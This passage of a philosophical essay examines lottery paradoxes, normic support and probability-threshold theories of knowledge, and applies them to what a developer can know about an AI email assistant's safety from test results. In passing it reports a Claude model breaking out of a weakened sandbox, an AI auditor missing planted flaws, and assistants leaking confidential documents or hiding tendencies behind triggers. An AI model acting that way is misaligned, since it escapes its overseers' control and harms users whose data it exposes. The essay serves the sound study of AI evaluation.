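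Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio add a puzzle about people who receive such a conclusion second-hand. Suzy makes a chain of a million deductions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong unnoticed, so she has the same 37 per cent chance of making no errors. Suppose that every step goes right. If each competent deduction extends her knowledge, she knows the final result. John, who can't follow the deductions but knows how risky the chain is, overhears the result and believes it. He seems not to know it. Yet in every close world his belief is true exactly when Suzy's is, so the safety condition can't explain the difference. A regulator who sees only the conclusion of the developer's argument is in much the same position as John, and would have to examine the premises to improve on it.

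## Normic support: would a failure need explaining?

Whether a belief could easily have been false depends on facts the believer may not know, such as the finances of Jimmy's lottery company. Martin Smith's theory starts from the believer's evidence instead. Suppose her evidence is true but her belief is false. Must something have gone wrong, or could she just have been unlucky?

The theory is about justified belief, but it bears on knowledge because Smith takes a justified belief to be a good candidate for knowledge. The believer has done her part, and whether she knows depends on things outside her control. If he is right, Anna didn't know on Friday that she would lose, because her belief was never a candidate for knowledge.

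### Ninety-nine gatecrashers and one witness

In *What Else Justification Could Be*, Smith rejects what he calls the risk minimisation conception of justification. It holds that the more probable a claim is on your evidence, the more justified you are in believing it, and that you are justified outright once the risk of error is small enough. The view is appealing because, if justification doesn't require certainty, it is hard to see what it could require except a low risk of error.

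Smith tests the view on an example adapted from L. Jonathan Cohen. A hundred people attend a concert, but the organisers sold only one ticket, so 99 people got in without paying. All we know about Joe is that he was there. The chance that he is a gatecrasher is 99 per cent, yet most of us would hesitate to tell his employer that he is one, let alone punish him. Suppose that instead of these figures we have a witness who says she clearly saw Joe climbing the fence. Witnesses lie and make mistakes, so her testimony probably makes his guilt less than 99 per cent likely, but we would normally believe her. If justification depended only on the risk of error, the figures would be a better reason than her testimony to believe that Joe is a gatecrasher, but her testimony seems to be the better reason.

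Courts tend to share this reluctance. Smith's *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* describes a lawsuit over a 1941 accident in Winthrop, Massachusetts, in which a bus forced a driver into a parked car and did not stop. Nobody could identify the bus, but only one company, Rapid Transit, ran a line on that street. The driver's claim met the textbook standard for a civil case, which is that the claim be more likely true than false, but she lost both at trial and on appeal.

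A Michigan court did hold Hertz liable for damage caused by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, on evidence that Hertz owned 90 per cent of such trucks. Smith doesn't count this as an exception, because a truck that carries a company's logo but belongs to somebody else needs explaining, even if we know how often this happens. On his view, attaching a number to evidence doesn't make it purely statistical.

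### Normal and frequent

If the witness says she saw Joe climb the fence and Joe is innocent, something must explain her false testimony. Perhaps she lied, or mistook someone else for him. If we have only the figures, Joe may simply be the one person who paid, and that needs no further explanation. Smith bases his theory on this difference. Evidence normically supports a claim when it would take more explanation for the evidence to be true and the claim false than for both to be true.

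Something can be normal in this sense without being frequent. Smith imagines a man called Tim who would get home by six every day if roadworks did not keep delaying him. Even if Tim is late more often than not, he would still normally be home by six, because each late arrival has a cause that interferes with the usual course of things. Conversely, a winning lottery ticket is very rare but needs no more explanation than a losing one.

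Smith also defines normic support using possible worlds, which he ranks by how normal they are rather than how close they are to ours. Evidence E normically supports a claim P if P is true in all the most normal worlds in which E is true. E supports P more strongly than another claim Q if, with E true, circumstances would have to be more abnormal for P to be false than for Q to be false.

Anna's evidence on Friday was that the lottery was fair and that her ticket was one of a million. Each ticket, including her ticket 54, wins in some of the most normal worlds where this is true. Her evidence therefore gives no normic support to the claim that she will lose. Selling a billion tickets would not change this, since ticket 54 would still win in some of the most normal worlds. On Sunday the newspaper does give her normic support for it, because a wrong number in the paper would need explaining.

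The theory also handles Zhao's no-prize lottery, which caused trouble for the safety condition. Jimmy could not easily have won, but his evidence was that a company had advertised a lottery with one winner. Normally such a company pays out, and the winner might be anyone with a ticket. Jimmy therefore has no more normic support than Anna, which fits the impression that he knows no more than she does.

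Normic support does not guarantee truth. In one of Smith's examples, Bob watches a lottery draw on television and the announcer, who is hallucinating, reads out the wrong number. Bob has won but believes he has lost, and Smith considers him justified because he had no evidence of the mistake. Since Bob's belief is false, it fails both the sensitivity condition and the safety condition. A developer whose tests had gone wrong in some bizarre way could likewise be justified in believing that a dangerous model was harmless, but her belief would not be knowledge.

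One objection to this use of "justified" is that most participants in the survey Smith ran with Ebert and Durbach called Harry's lottery belief justified, but under Smith's theory it never is. Their judgments about knowledge fit the theory much better. Someone who thinks that ordinary speakers use "justified" correctly could still accept normic support as a requirement for knowledge.

### Combining premises without adding risk

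Normic support obeys multi-premise closure. If the evidence normically supports each of P and Q, then both are true in all the most normal worlds in which the evidence is true, so the evidence also supports their conjunction. The same holds for any number of premises, and the conjunction has exactly as much support as its least supported premise. So if each of the developer's 100 premises has normic support, their conjunction does too, even though the premises were probably not all true.

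On this account, a belief can be justified even when it is very probably false. Smith imagines that fifty people have accepted his invitation to dinner, and that each is 90 per cent likely to come. If Barbara doesn't come after accepting, there must be some explanation, such as a cold or a car accident, so he has normic support for believing that she will come. He has the same support for each of the others, and so for believing that all fifty will come. But if the guests' decisions are independent, the chance of that is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about one in 200.

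Smith considers two responses. He could require that a justified belief be reasonably probable as well as normically supported, which would mean giving up multi-premise closure for justification. Or he could accept that he is justified in believing that everyone will come. He is inclined to take the second, more radical option seriously, because it would be odd to say of each guest that they will come but refuse to say that they all will. He adds that when we are worried about accidents and colds, we also become reluctant to say flatly that Barbara will come.

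Chen (2019), in *Martin Smith*, a review of Smith's book, presses the point by adding a large bet. If the host orders dinner for everyone and someone stays away, he loses all his money and may go to jail. Ordering because he believes everyone will come would be irrational. Smith agrees, and offers a version of the theory in which the support has to exceed a threshold that can rise with the stakes. This helps with the dinner order, but it is still odd that someone could be justified in believing something that is almost certainly false. For a claim about whether a model is dangerous, it is safer to require both high probability and normic support.

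### Heart attacks, marathons of luck and cold hits

Vogel and Hawthorne argued that much everyday knowledge has the same structure as a lottery. Smith thinks the likeness is often superficial. If an apparently healthy woman dies of a heart attack tonight, something must have been wrong with her heart, whereas a ticket can win without anything unusual happening. We can therefore be justified in believing that she will be at work tomorrow. Anna isn't justified in believing that she won't be able to afford a safari, because a win for ticket 54 would be perfectly normal. Smith accepts that some everyday beliefs may be like Anna's and thinks we should add "probably" to them.

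All this depends on whether we can tell what needs explaining, and Chen complains that the book never gives a detailed account of this. For each of a hundred guests invited to a party, it seems normal that the guest will come, but it also seems normal that at least one of them won't. Chen also points out that neither a forecast of a 90 per cent chance of rain nor a forecast of 10 per cent gives normic support to the claim that it will rain. Yet the first forecast plainly supports the claim better than the second. Smith can reply that the first makes rain more probable, and that probability is a different kind of support. But a theory of justification ought to explain how the two kinds work together, and he has said less about that.

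Our sense of what needs explaining can also mislead us. Suppose that Sue enters a lottery with 100 tickets every year for fifty years. Most people feel they can know that she won't win all fifty. The chance that she will is one in 10<sup>100</sup>, the same as the chance of winning a single lottery with 10<sup>100</sup> tickets, yet people feel they can't know that she will lose that one. If Sue won fifty times running, we would suspect a fix. Smith attributes this to a bias against patterns, a tendency to believe that a striking sequence can't come from chance. He expects our sense that the fifty wins need explaining to fade once we see them as one of 10<sup>100</sup> equally likely combinations. He may be right, but then our sense that something needs explaining is not a reliable test of whether it does. *Normalcy, Understanding and the Problem of Statistical Evidence* (2019) argues that,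 by Smith's own standards, a theory centred on explanation itself does better.

Legal evidence provides harder cases. Police sometimes run crime-scene DNA through a database and match it to somebody with no other known link to the crime. Lawyers call this a cold hit. An innocent person can match by chance, however unlikely that is, so a cold hit alone does not normically support guilt. Di Bello argues in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support* that if this is right, virtually no other trial evidence gives normic support either, because a witness also matches features of the defendant to features of the offender, and somebody else might share them.

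Smith, in *More on Normic Support and the Criminal Standard of Proof*, concedes the point for fingerprints. In 2004, FBI examiners wrongly matched a print connected with the Madrid bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Smith also concedes it for a witness who offers only a description, such as a slim man with brown hair and a moustache. But he denies it for a woman who says that her brother, who was having dinner with her, hit another diner. If she is wrong, she must be lying, deluded or fooled by an impostor, because she didn't identify her brother by a list of features that a stranger might share.

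Smith also mentions a weaker relation, approximate normic support. Evidence gives a claim this support when there would very probably be some special explanation if the claim were false. A cold hit may qualify, since laboratory errors and contamination are probably a more common source of false matches than coincidence. The figures about Joe would not, because if he is innocent, he just happens to be the person who paid, and that needs no special explanation.

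### A student at a bullfight

Blome-Tillmann, in *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, argues that statistics can give normic support. In his example, climate change threatens 98 per cent of insects but not the bark beetle. The fact that the bark beetle is not threatened needs more explanation than if it were, so the 98 per cent figure normically supports the false claim that climate change threatens the bark beetle. If we had instead picked an insect at random and it turned out to be one of the 2 per cent, that would need no explanation. Blome-Tillmann thinks that Smith's treatment of gatecrashers appeals to us only because the examples involve random picking.

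He therefore describes a defendant who was not picked at random. A thousand people attend a bullfight, but only 300 have paid. Anonymous activists leave flyers claiming responsibility for the gatecrashing. The organisers sue Luis, a 22-year-old political science student, and produce surveys in which 86 per cent of people aged 20 to 25, and 83 per cent of people with a background in the social sciences or humanities, disapprove of bullfighting. If Luis gatecrashed as a protester, we understand why he was there, but if he paid, we want to know why such a person would go to a bullfight. So the evidence normically supports the claim that he gatecrashed, but it would be wrong for a court to find against him.

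If Luis did pay, that may not need much explaining. About one in seven people his age do not disapprove of bullfighting, and he might just be one of them, as Joe might just be the person with a ticket. The case against Luis also depends on the flyers, which are not statistical evidence. And Smith proposed normic support as necessary but not sufficient for a verdict, so he can agree that the court should not find against Luis. But if he does, something other than a lack of normic support must explain why, and it might explain Joe's case too. The bark beetle case still shows that a statistic can sometimes create a need for explanation.

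### One mistake among many

In *Justification, Knowledge, and Normality*, Littlejohn and Dutant raise two further problems. In the first, you take an eye test and read a long series of letters, each of which looks perfectly clear. Your doctor then tells you that you made only one mistake. For each letter, you still seem justified in believing that it was what it looked like, and you also seem justified in believing the doctor. But these beliefs can't all be true. On Smith's theory, everything you are justified in believing is true in the most normal worlds, so your justified beliefs can never contradict one another.

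Smith has to give something up. He could say that you are justified about every letter except one, because a mistake about that letter would be the most normal. But you cannot detect which letter that is, and his theory was supposed to judge beliefs by the believer's evidence. He could instead say that you are no longer justified about any letter and are justified only in believing that you got all but one right. Littlejohn and Dutant think this is too sceptical. They imagine a judge who learns from an informant that, over many years, she has convicted one innocent person. If the news destroyed her justification for believing each defendant guilty, she would be in the same position with each of them as we are with Joe, and it seems she should release them all.

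A developer could be in the same position. Suppose a reviewer has checked her 100 premises and reports that exactly one is false, without saying which. She plainly can't keep believing all 100, and her argument fails if it needs them all. It is much less plausible that she must suspend judgment on whether the log records every message.

Only some reasons to expect a mistake raise the problem. If the developer expects one only because arguments of this length usually contain one, her reason is statistical, and Smith can say that it gives no normic support to the claim that a premise is false. The reviewer's report does give that claim normic support, because it is testimony. Smith could avoid the result by considering only the part of the evidence that bears on each premise, but Littlejohn and Dutant show that this gives up most of the theory's logic. For instance, it would no longer follow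 that someone justified in believing two things together is justified in believing each.

Their other problem concerns statements such as "dogs bark, but I don't know that they do". Nobody seems able to believe such a thing justifiably, but Smith's rules permit it:

1. Suppose that your evidence supports a claim without supporting the further claim that you know it. A glance at a clock might do this for a claim about exactly where the hand is.
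2. By a rule of Smith's system, you can add to your evidence anything that it does not already tell against, and it will still support what it supported before.
3. So you can add "I don't know this claim", and your evidence will still support the claim.
4. Your evidence now supports the claim and also supports "I don't know it". By closure, it supports the two together.

A defender of normic support could add a rule that learning one doesn't know a claim removes the support for it. That would fit how we normally reason, but the theory doesn't currently include such a rule.

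Littlejohn and Dutant prefer to make normality a condition on knowledge. They propose that you know something if your basis for believing it would lead you only to true beliefs in every situation at least as normal as your own. They then define justification in terms of knowledge, for example as having a belief that someone exactly like you on the inside could know to be true. Anna still doesn't meet the condition for knowledge, since a person who relies on the odds holds a false belief in some situations as normal as hers. The eye test is no longer a problem, because each of your beliefs about the letters could be knowledge even though they couldn't all be knowledge together. Adopting their proposal makes little difference to the question of what a developer can know.

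### What a leak would tell the developer

Suppose the developer knows that assistants of this kind forward a confidential document about once in a million tasks, because of randomness in how they choose words. Her assistant passes 10,000 tests, goes into use, and leaks a document in the third month. The leak needs no explanation beyond what she already knew. The passes therefore give no normic support to the deployment claim or the next-output claim. Another million passes would not change this, just as another million tickets would not help Anna.

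The claim about the failure rate also does surprisingly badly on Smith's theory. A model that failed one task in a thousand would have to be remarkably lucky to pass all 10,000 tests, but if Smith is right about Sue, such luck needs no special explanation. The random draw of tasks might simply have missed every failure. So his theory seems to imply that the developer is not justified in believing outright that the rate is below one in a thousand, only that it very probably is. The cautious belief may be enough for her purposes. But the implication is hard to accept in general, because it would apply to every conclusion that anyone draws from a random sample.

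The absence claim may do better than either if the developer tests systematically instead of sampling tasks at random. Suppose she works through every kind of request, tool and setting in which she can imagine the assistant leaking a document, tests each many times, and takes care that none of the tests appeared in its training. If the assistant passes every test but still has the tendency, one of her assumptions must be wrong. Perhaps the tests got into the training data, or the tendency appears only in response to a hidden trigger. Like the witness's lie or mistake, either would explain why the evidence was misleading, so the passes may give normic support to the claim that the tendency is absent.

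Smith's account of testimony helps to separate the two cases. He says that when someone testifies to something false, the explanation may be that she was insincere, that something interfered with her perception or her mind, or that her evidence was too weak. A regulator who hears from a trustworthy developer that the assistant is not dangerous initially has normic support for that claim. Under questioning, the developer may admit that her only evidence is a random sample, which could miss rare failures by luck. Her being wrong would then need no special explanation, so the regulator loses the normic support. If she can show instead that only a concealed or broken test could have hidden a dangerous tendency, the regulator keeps it.

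Suppose that 98 per cent of models with a record like this one turn out to be harmless. If this model is dangerous, we will want to know why, as with the bark beetle, and its training data may explain it. But if the same training with a different random start would have produced a harmless model, there may be no explanation beyond chance. The figure would then support the absence claim only in the way the odds support Anna's belief.

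For present models, the description without normic support usually fits best. Even the best-behaved Claude model in Anthropic's weakened sandbox sometimes broke out, so another break-out would hardly be an anomaly. The AI auditor in AuditBench missed many planted flaws even with its best tool, so a clean audit result can be wrong without anything unusual having happened.

Failures can be common and still be abnormal if each has its own interfering cause, as the roadworks caused Tim's delays. A defender of present tests might say the same of a model's failures, but this requires harmless behaviour to be the model's default, as getting home by six is Tim's. That is doubtful, because a language model first learns to continue text of every kind and behaves well only because further training taught it to, so its good behaviour needs explaining at least as much as its lapses do.

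Even if the tests are thorough and a hidden danger would need a special explanation, many such explanations may be possible. Smith notes that a claim can have normic support and still be improbable if many separate things could have interfered and one of them probably did, though nobody has identified it. Suppose the absence claim depends on ten independent assumptions about the tests, each 90 per cent likely to hold. The chance that all ten hold is about 35 per cent. Approximate normic support would not solve this, since it concerns how an error would arise, not how likely one is.

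How a developer investigates failures therefore matters as much as how many tests she runs. If she traces an earlier version's leaks to a particular fault, and the leaks stop once she fixes it, she has some reason to treat any further leak as an exception that needs explaining. If the best explanation she can find is that models sometimes leak documents, another leak would need no further explanation.

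## Knowing a regularity from repeated trials

According to Smith's theory, a random sample can justify us only in believing that something is very probably true. Yet pollsters, engineers and medical researchers all seem to learn facts, not just probabilities, from random samples. Anyone who thinks they do has to explain why Anna doesn't learn that her ticket will lose just by knowing the odds. One theory that tries to explain this began with a puzzle about coins.

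### A thousand coins in a row

Dorr, Goodman and Hawthorne, in *Knowing Against the Odds*, imagine a man who has laid out 1,000 fair coins. He will flip them in order and stop as soon as one lands heads. You know these rules, and he has not started yet. As it happens, coin 2 will land heads, so he will never reach coin 3. It seems that you know he won't reach coin 1,000, because he would first have to flip 999 tails in a row, and the chance of that is less than one in 10<sup>300</sup>. Yet the following four claims can't all be true:

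1. You know that he won't reach coin 1,000.
2. For any coin after the first, if you know that he won't reach it, you know that the coin before it won't land tails.
3. For any coin, if you know that it won't land tails, you know that he won't reach it.
4. You don't know that he won't reach coin 1.

Claims 1 and 2 imply that you know coin 999 won't land tails. Claim 3 then implies that you know he won't reach coin 999. Claim 2 then implies that you know coin 998 won't land tails. Repeating these two steps down the row implies that you know he won't reach coin 1. But he is about to flip coin 1, so claim 4 is obviously true.

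Claim 2 is hard to deny, because tails on one coin would send him on to the next. Claim 3 is also appealing, because a fair coin lands tails half the time, so it seems you can know that one won't land tails only if you know that nobody will flip it. But Dorr and colleagues reject claim 3 in order to keep claim 1. It follows that there is some coin in the row that you know won't land tails, even though for all you know he will flip it.

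They think that giving up claim 1 would be much worse. Consider a leaf on a maple tree that sheds all its leaves every winter. If the leaf is on the tree at the start of any given hour, it will very probably still be there at the end. Suppose we accept a principle like claim 3, that if for all you know the leaf will be there at the start of an hour, then for all you know it will be there at the end. Applying it hour by hour, we conclude that for all you know the leaf will still be on the tree in February. But if we know anything about the future, we know that it won't be. We would also know less about the present, since someone who can't know now that the leaf will be gone by February presumably won't know in February that it is gone, unless she goes and looks.

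Dorr and colleagues do not think that truth and a high chance are enough for knowledge. Suppose that, against the odds, the man reaches coin 1,000 and it lands heads. It was true all along, and overwhelmingly probable, that coin 1,000 would not land tails. They find it implausible that you could have known this in advance. They therefore keep a weaker version of claim 3: if somebody will in fact flip a fair coin, you don't know that it won't land tails.

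### Drawing a line at 99 per cent

Rothschild and Spectre, in *At the threshold of knowledge*, argue that claim 3 fails. They assume that you can know something only if its probability on your evidence reaches some threshold. If the threshold is 99 per cent, you can't know that the man won't reach coin 7. His chance of reaching it is 1 in 64, so the probability that he won't is 98.4 per cent, which is too low. The chance that he reaches coin 7 and it lands tails is 1 in 128, so the probability that it won't land tails is 99.2 per cent, which is high enough. You may therefore know that coin 7 won't land tails without knowing that he won't reach it.

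They also explain why claim 3 is so tempting. "This coin won't land tails" sounds like "this coin will land heads", which nobody could know of a fair coin. But in this set-up the first sentence means only that one of the first seven coins will land heads. If you found out that the man had reached coin 7, you should give up that belief rather than conclude that coin 7 will land heads.

A threshold view of this kind solves the puzzle, but it doesn't settle what else knowledge requires, so it doesn't explain why Anna doesn't know that she will lose. Rothschild and Spectre also accept that their view conflicts with multi-premise closure. They are less worried about scepticism than Dorr and colleagues are. They say that a leaf that behaved like the row of coins would be highly unrealistic, and that the decay of radioactive atoms would be a better comparison. It isn't clear how much everyday knowledge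 depends on processes like that.

Smith gives up claim 1. A run of 999 tails needs no more explanation than any other run, so on his theory you are justified in believing only that the man is extremely unlikely to reach coin 1,000. He denies that the same holds for the leaf. If shedding leaves serves a purpose for the tree and finishes unless something interferes, a leaf still hanging there at the end of winter would need explaining, so you can justifiably believe that it will be gone. The principle about successive hours then fails for the same reason as the argument that no number of grains makes a heap because one grain never makes the difference. If shedding is as random as flipping coins, we can justifiably believe only that the leaf will very probably be gone. Smith's position is consistent, but it makes what we know about leaves depend on a question of botany that most of us have never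 considered.

### How probabilities might give knowledge

Goodman and Salow (2021), in *Knowledge from Probability*, offer a theory that keeps a threshold and also explains Anna's ignorance. It works in these steps:

1. Your evidence rules out some possibilities and leaves others open.
2. The context supplies a question, which sorts the open possibilities into answers.
3. A prior probability distribution, updated on your evidence, gives each answer a probability. The more probable an answer is, the more normal it counts as being.
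4. The context also sets a threshold, such as 99 per cent.
5. Starting with the most probable answer, add answers in order of probability, taking any that are tied together, until their total probability reaches the threshold. You are then entitled to believe that the true answer is among them, and nothing stronger.
6. If one of the most probable answers is in fact true, everything you believe in this way is knowledge. If the truth lies further down the list, you can't rule out any answer that is at least as probable as the true one, so you may know less.

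For the row of coins, the question is "Which coin will land heads?" and the threshold is 99 per cent. Coin 1 has a probability of 1/2, coin 2 has 1/4, and so on. The probabilities for the first six coins add up to 98.4 per cent and those for the first seven to 99.2 per cent, so you believe that one of the first seven will land heads. Claim 3 fails at coin 7, just as it does for Rothschild and Spectre.

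Anna's question is "Which ticket will win?" All million answers are equally probable, so she has to treat them all alike and can't rule out any ticket. The row of coins is different because some of its outcomes are much less probable than others. High probability is still necessary for knowledge on this theory, but it is not sufficient.

The theory has surprising consequences for how beliefs change. Before the flipping starts, you believe that the man won't reach coin 8. If you then see coin 1 land tails, which you had never ruled out, the same reasoning now applies to coins 2 to 8, and you have to give up that belief. Goodman and Salow think this is right, though it breaks a widely accepted rule that learning something compatible with your beliefs should not make you drop any of them.

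### A coin that always lands heads

So far the theory has dealt with predictions about single events, but a developer wants to learn something general about a model. Goodman and Salow discuss a case of that kind. You know that a bag contains two coins, one fair and one double-headed. You take one out without looking and flip it 100 times, and it lands heads every time. They think that if we can ever know a lawful regularity from experience, you now know that the coin is double-headed.

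Goodman and Salow ask which coin you have and exactly how the 100 flips come out. At the start, the probability that the coin is double-headed is 1/2. A fair coin could produce any of 2<sup>100</sup> sequences, and each of these answers has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2<sup>100</sup>. After 100 heads, only two answers remain. Either the coin is double-headed, or it is fair and landed heads every time by chance. The first is 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) times as probable as the second. Goodman and Salow set the threshold at 99.999999 per cent, which "double-headed" easily reaches. With a threshold of 99 per cent, seven heads in a row would have been enough. They say that you could learn how many sides of a die are red in the same way, by rolling it often enough.

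Dorr and colleagues use a similar coin to argue against keeping claim 3. If you can learn that a coin isn't fair, there must be a first flip after which you know it. Just before that flip, for all you knew, the coin was fair. A principle strong enough to support claim 3 in general would then imply that, for all you knew, the coin was fair and about to land heads. Yet when it landed heads, you concluded that it wasn't fair, and so came to know it. They find this odd, and take it as a sign that such principles threaten our knowledge of chances as well as of the future.

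Goodman and Salow accept a result that looks just as odd. Before the first flip, you can't rule out that the coin is fair and will land heads 100 times, because that sequence is as probable as any other the fair coin could produce. After seeing 100 heads you can rule it out, although they are exactly what you would have seen if it were true. Goodman and Salow find this plausible because, on their theory, how normal one possibility is compared with another depends on your evidence. At the start, ruling out this sequence would have meant ruling out every sequence from the fair coin, and together these had a probability of 1/2. The 100 heads eliminated all the others, and the one that remains has almost no probability. This explanation is persuasive if you already think that knowledge of this kind depends on probabilities.

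The example works well partly because you know what is in the bag. Suppose it also holds a third coin, which lands tails on average once in 10,000 flips. That coin would land heads 100 times in a row 99 per cent of the time, so after your 100 heads, the probability that you hold the double-headed coin is only 50.25 per cent. You know that your coin is not the fair one, but you don't know that it will never land tails.

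### The assistant's 10,000 passes

The developer of the email assistant is in a similar position. The figures in this table are illustrative and use invented prior odds. In each row, the assistant is either flawless, meaning it never forwards a confidential document on any task in the stock, or a rival model of the kind described, and the two possibilities were equally probable before the tests.

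| The rival model | Probability that the assistant is flawless, after 10,000 passes | Passes needed to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Fails once in 1,000 tasks | 0.99995 | about 4,600 |
| Fails once in 10,000 tasks | 0.73 | about 46,000 |
| Fails once in a million tasks | 0.5025 | about 4.6 million |
| Never fails on the stock, but leaks documents in other circumstances | 0.5 | no number is enough |

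Each figure is 1 / (1 + the rival's chance of passing every test). For the rival that fails once in 10,000 tasks, that chance is 0.37, and 1 / 1.37 is 0.73. With a threshold of 99 per cent, the developer can rule out the first rival but none of the others. If the assistant is flawless, she therefore knows that its failure rate is not one in a thousand. The figure in the third row is the same as the one for the bag with the extra coin, because in both cases the rival had a 99 per cent chance of a clean record.

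No developer knows that her model must be one of two kinds, so it is more realistic to consider every possible failure rate. Suppose, again as an illustration, that before the tests she treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n passes and no failures, the probability that the rate is below x is 1 − (1 − x)<sup>n+1</sup>. After 10,000 passes, there is a 99 per cent probability that the rate is below about 4.6 in 10,000.

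Goodman and Salow's theory gives the same bound. When a question has a continuous range of answers, they rank the answers by probability density, roughly the probability per unit of length on the scale. After a clean record the density is highest at zero and falls steadily as the rate rises, so the developer starts at zero and includes higher rates until the range holds 99 per cent of the probability. That range runs from 0 to 4.6 in 10,000. However many tests the assistant passes, she is never entitled to believe that the rate is exactly zero, because on this prior any exact rate has a probability of zero.

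What she knows also depends on the true rate. If the rate is one in 10,000, her belief that it is below 4.6 in 10,000 is true, and on one version of the theory that belief is knowledge. Goodman and Salow also describe a version that leaves a margin for error around the truth, as Williamson thinks knowledge must. On that version, she knows only that the rate is below about 5.6 in 10,000. If she has been very lucky and the true rate is one in 1,000, her belief is false and she knows less.

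A run of passes may therefore let a developer know the rate claim without letting her know the absence claim. The passes are very weak evidence against very low failure rates and, as the last row of the table shows, no evidence at all against the possibility that the model misbehaves only in circumstances the tests didn't cover.

### A hundred coins and three theories

All this depends on the question, the prior and the threshold, and critics have concentrated on the question. Smith, in *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness*, compares three theories of justified belief on a simple case. Someone is about to flip 100 fair coins. Most of us feel justified in believing that they won't all land heads, but less so in ruling out a particular jumbled sequence that starts heads, tails, tails, heads. Yet the two sequences are equally likely. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the theories give these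 results:

- If high probability is enough for justification, you may rule out any sequence you care to name. You may believe that there will be between 42 and 58 heads, but also that there will be at least 44, that there will be at most 56, and that there won't be exactly 50. It seems arbitrary to hold all these beliefs.
- On Smith's own theory, you can't rule out any sequence, because none would need special explanation. You may believe that there will very probably be between 42 and 58 heads, but not that there will be.
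- On Goodman and Salow's theory, if the question is how many heads there will be, you may believe that there will be between 42 and 58, and nothing stronger. You may therefore rule out 100 heads, but not a jumbled sequence with 50.

Goodman and Salow's results are the closest to what most people would say. But Smith imagines that each coin has a yellow dot on one side, sometimes heads and sometimes tails. The number of dots showing after 100 flips has the same distribution as the number of heads, so it seems that you should be as entitled to believe that between 42 and 58 dots will show as that between 42 and 58 heads will. If you hold both beliefs, learning about the dots has taught you something about how the coins will land. If you give up the belief about heads, learning about the dots has made you lose knowledge. Neither makes sense, because the dots don't affect the flips. On Goodman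 and Salow's theory, the question may change to how many heads and how many dots there will be, and if half the dots are on heads sides, the range for heads widens to between 40 and 60.

Smith also imagines a lottery decided by 100 coin flips, in which each ticket has a different sequence of heads and tails. Your sequence has 59 heads and your friend Bruce's has 58. If you are justified in believing that there will be at most 58 heads, you are justified in believing that your ticket will lose, but not that Bruce's will. It would then seem rational to offer Bruce money to swap tickets, though both are equally likely to win. Goodman and Salow could reply, as Hill and Schechter did about selling a lottery ticket for a penny, that such decisions should depend on probabilities. That reply would weaken the link between justified belief and action, which Smith wants to keep.

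Smith's theory has trouble with measurement. Goodman and Salow (2022), in *Epistemology Normalized*, point out that a bathroom scale is slightly wrong each time for many small, random reasons, and that the total error behaves much like the number of heads in a long run of coin flips. If we can't rule out 100 heads, it seems we can't rule out a huge error in the scale either, so we never learn from it what anyone weighs. Smith answers that a scale, unlike a set of coins, has a function. A scale that shows a wildly wrong weight isn't working properly, whatever the cause, so the error needs explaining. He admits that this defence is fragile, because if you know of a particular random process that would upset the reading, you may lose your justification for trusting it. A developer who tests a model on a random sample is in that position, since she knows the draw could produce a misleading record.

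Smith leans towards his own theory but says that his arguments don't settle the matter. He also denies that the double-headed coin is a good model of how we come to believe in laws of nature, but leaves his reasons for another occasion. Until he gives them, the coin case counts against his theory, because it is hard to believe that someone who has seen 100 heads doesn't know which of the two coins she holds.

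### Who chooses the question

The choice of question also affects the verdict on lotteries, which may seem less contrived than Smith's dots. If the question is whether ticket 54 will win, there are only two answers, and "no" has a probability of 99.9999 per cent. Anna may then believe that she will lose, and if she does lose, she knew it all along. Goodman and Salow notice this consequence and say that someone who objects to such easy knowledge might deny that any context supplies a question of that kind, though they also cite arguments that some contexts do.

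Suppose an employee knows that the email assistant fails on one task in a million, at random. If the question is whether the next response will be harmful, he knows that it won't be, provided that it is in fact harmless. If the question is which of the next million responses, if any, will be harmful, the most probable answer is "none", at 37 per cent. The next most probable are a million equally probable answers, each naming a different response as the only harmful one, and he must include them all to reach 99 per cent. He ends up believing that at most four of the million responses will be harmful, but he can't rule out that the next response will be one of them. Most people would share this second verdict, as they do about Anna.

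The same device lets Goodman and Salow handle long arguments. The developer may know that the log records every message, relative to the question whether it does, and she may know each of her other 99 premises relative to its own question. But relative to the question which of the 100 premises are true, she is entitled to believe only that at most four are false. Knowledge is closed under deduction relative to any one question, but she can't combine what she knows relative to different questions. In their 2022 paper, Goodman and Salow also consider a rival account that treats independent matters as separate dimensions of normality. It lets her know that all 100 premises are true, even when that is improbable. They say they have no settled view on which account is right.

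This flexibility means that a developer who claims to know the next response will be harmless and a regulator who denies that she knows it may both be speaking truly, each relative to a different question. Goodman and Salow say that explaining how a context supplies its question is an urgent problem. Without an explanation, anyone who wants to claim knowledge can look for a question that makes the claim true. The rate claim is less open to this abuse than the next-output claim, because "What is the failure rate?" is the natural question to ask about a random sample, and the bound follows directly from the sample.

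Goodman and Salow also mention a smaller flaw. Suppose that Alice holds 999 tickets in a lottery and each of a million other players holds 1,000. Alice is the least likely winner, so the theory lets you rule out her and nobody else. They suggest a stricter rule that lets you rule out an answer only if it is also far less probable than the true one. Under this rule you can no longer rule Alice out, and the bound for the email assistant stays at about 4.6 in 10,000.

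### The prior and the threshold

The threshold matters less than the question, because its effect is easy to calculate. With the same even prior over all rates, a threshold of 95 per cent gives a bound of 3 in 10,000, the same figure that the standard statistical formula gives. A threshold of 99.9 per cent raises the bound to 6.9 in 10,000. The threshold that Goodman and Salow chose for the double-headed coin raises it to about 1.8 in a thousand, so the developer no longer knows even that the rate is below one in a thousand.

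The prior is a more serious difficulty for the absence claim. Suppose the developer starts by giving a probability of one half to the assistant being flawless on the stock, and spreads the other half evenly over all failure rates from 0 to 1. After 10,000 passes, the probability that the assistant is flawless is 99.99 per cent. The figure is so high because an even spread puts almost all of the second half on models that fail often, which the tests would have caught at once. If she instead spreads that half evenly over orders of magnitude, giving rates between one in a million and one in 100,000 as much weight as rates between one in ten and one, the probability after the same passes is only 77 per cent. With a threshold of 99 per cent, she could know on the first prior that the assistant is flawless, but not on the second.

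The rate claim depends much less on the prior. On both of these priors, the probability that the assistant fails less than once in a thousand tasks is above 99.99 per cent. Even a sceptic who began with odds of 999 to 1 that it fails once in a thousand tasks rather than never would end up about 96 per cent sure that it is flawless. She would still be wrong to conclude that it is flawless if she had overlooked the possibility that it fails once in a million tasks.

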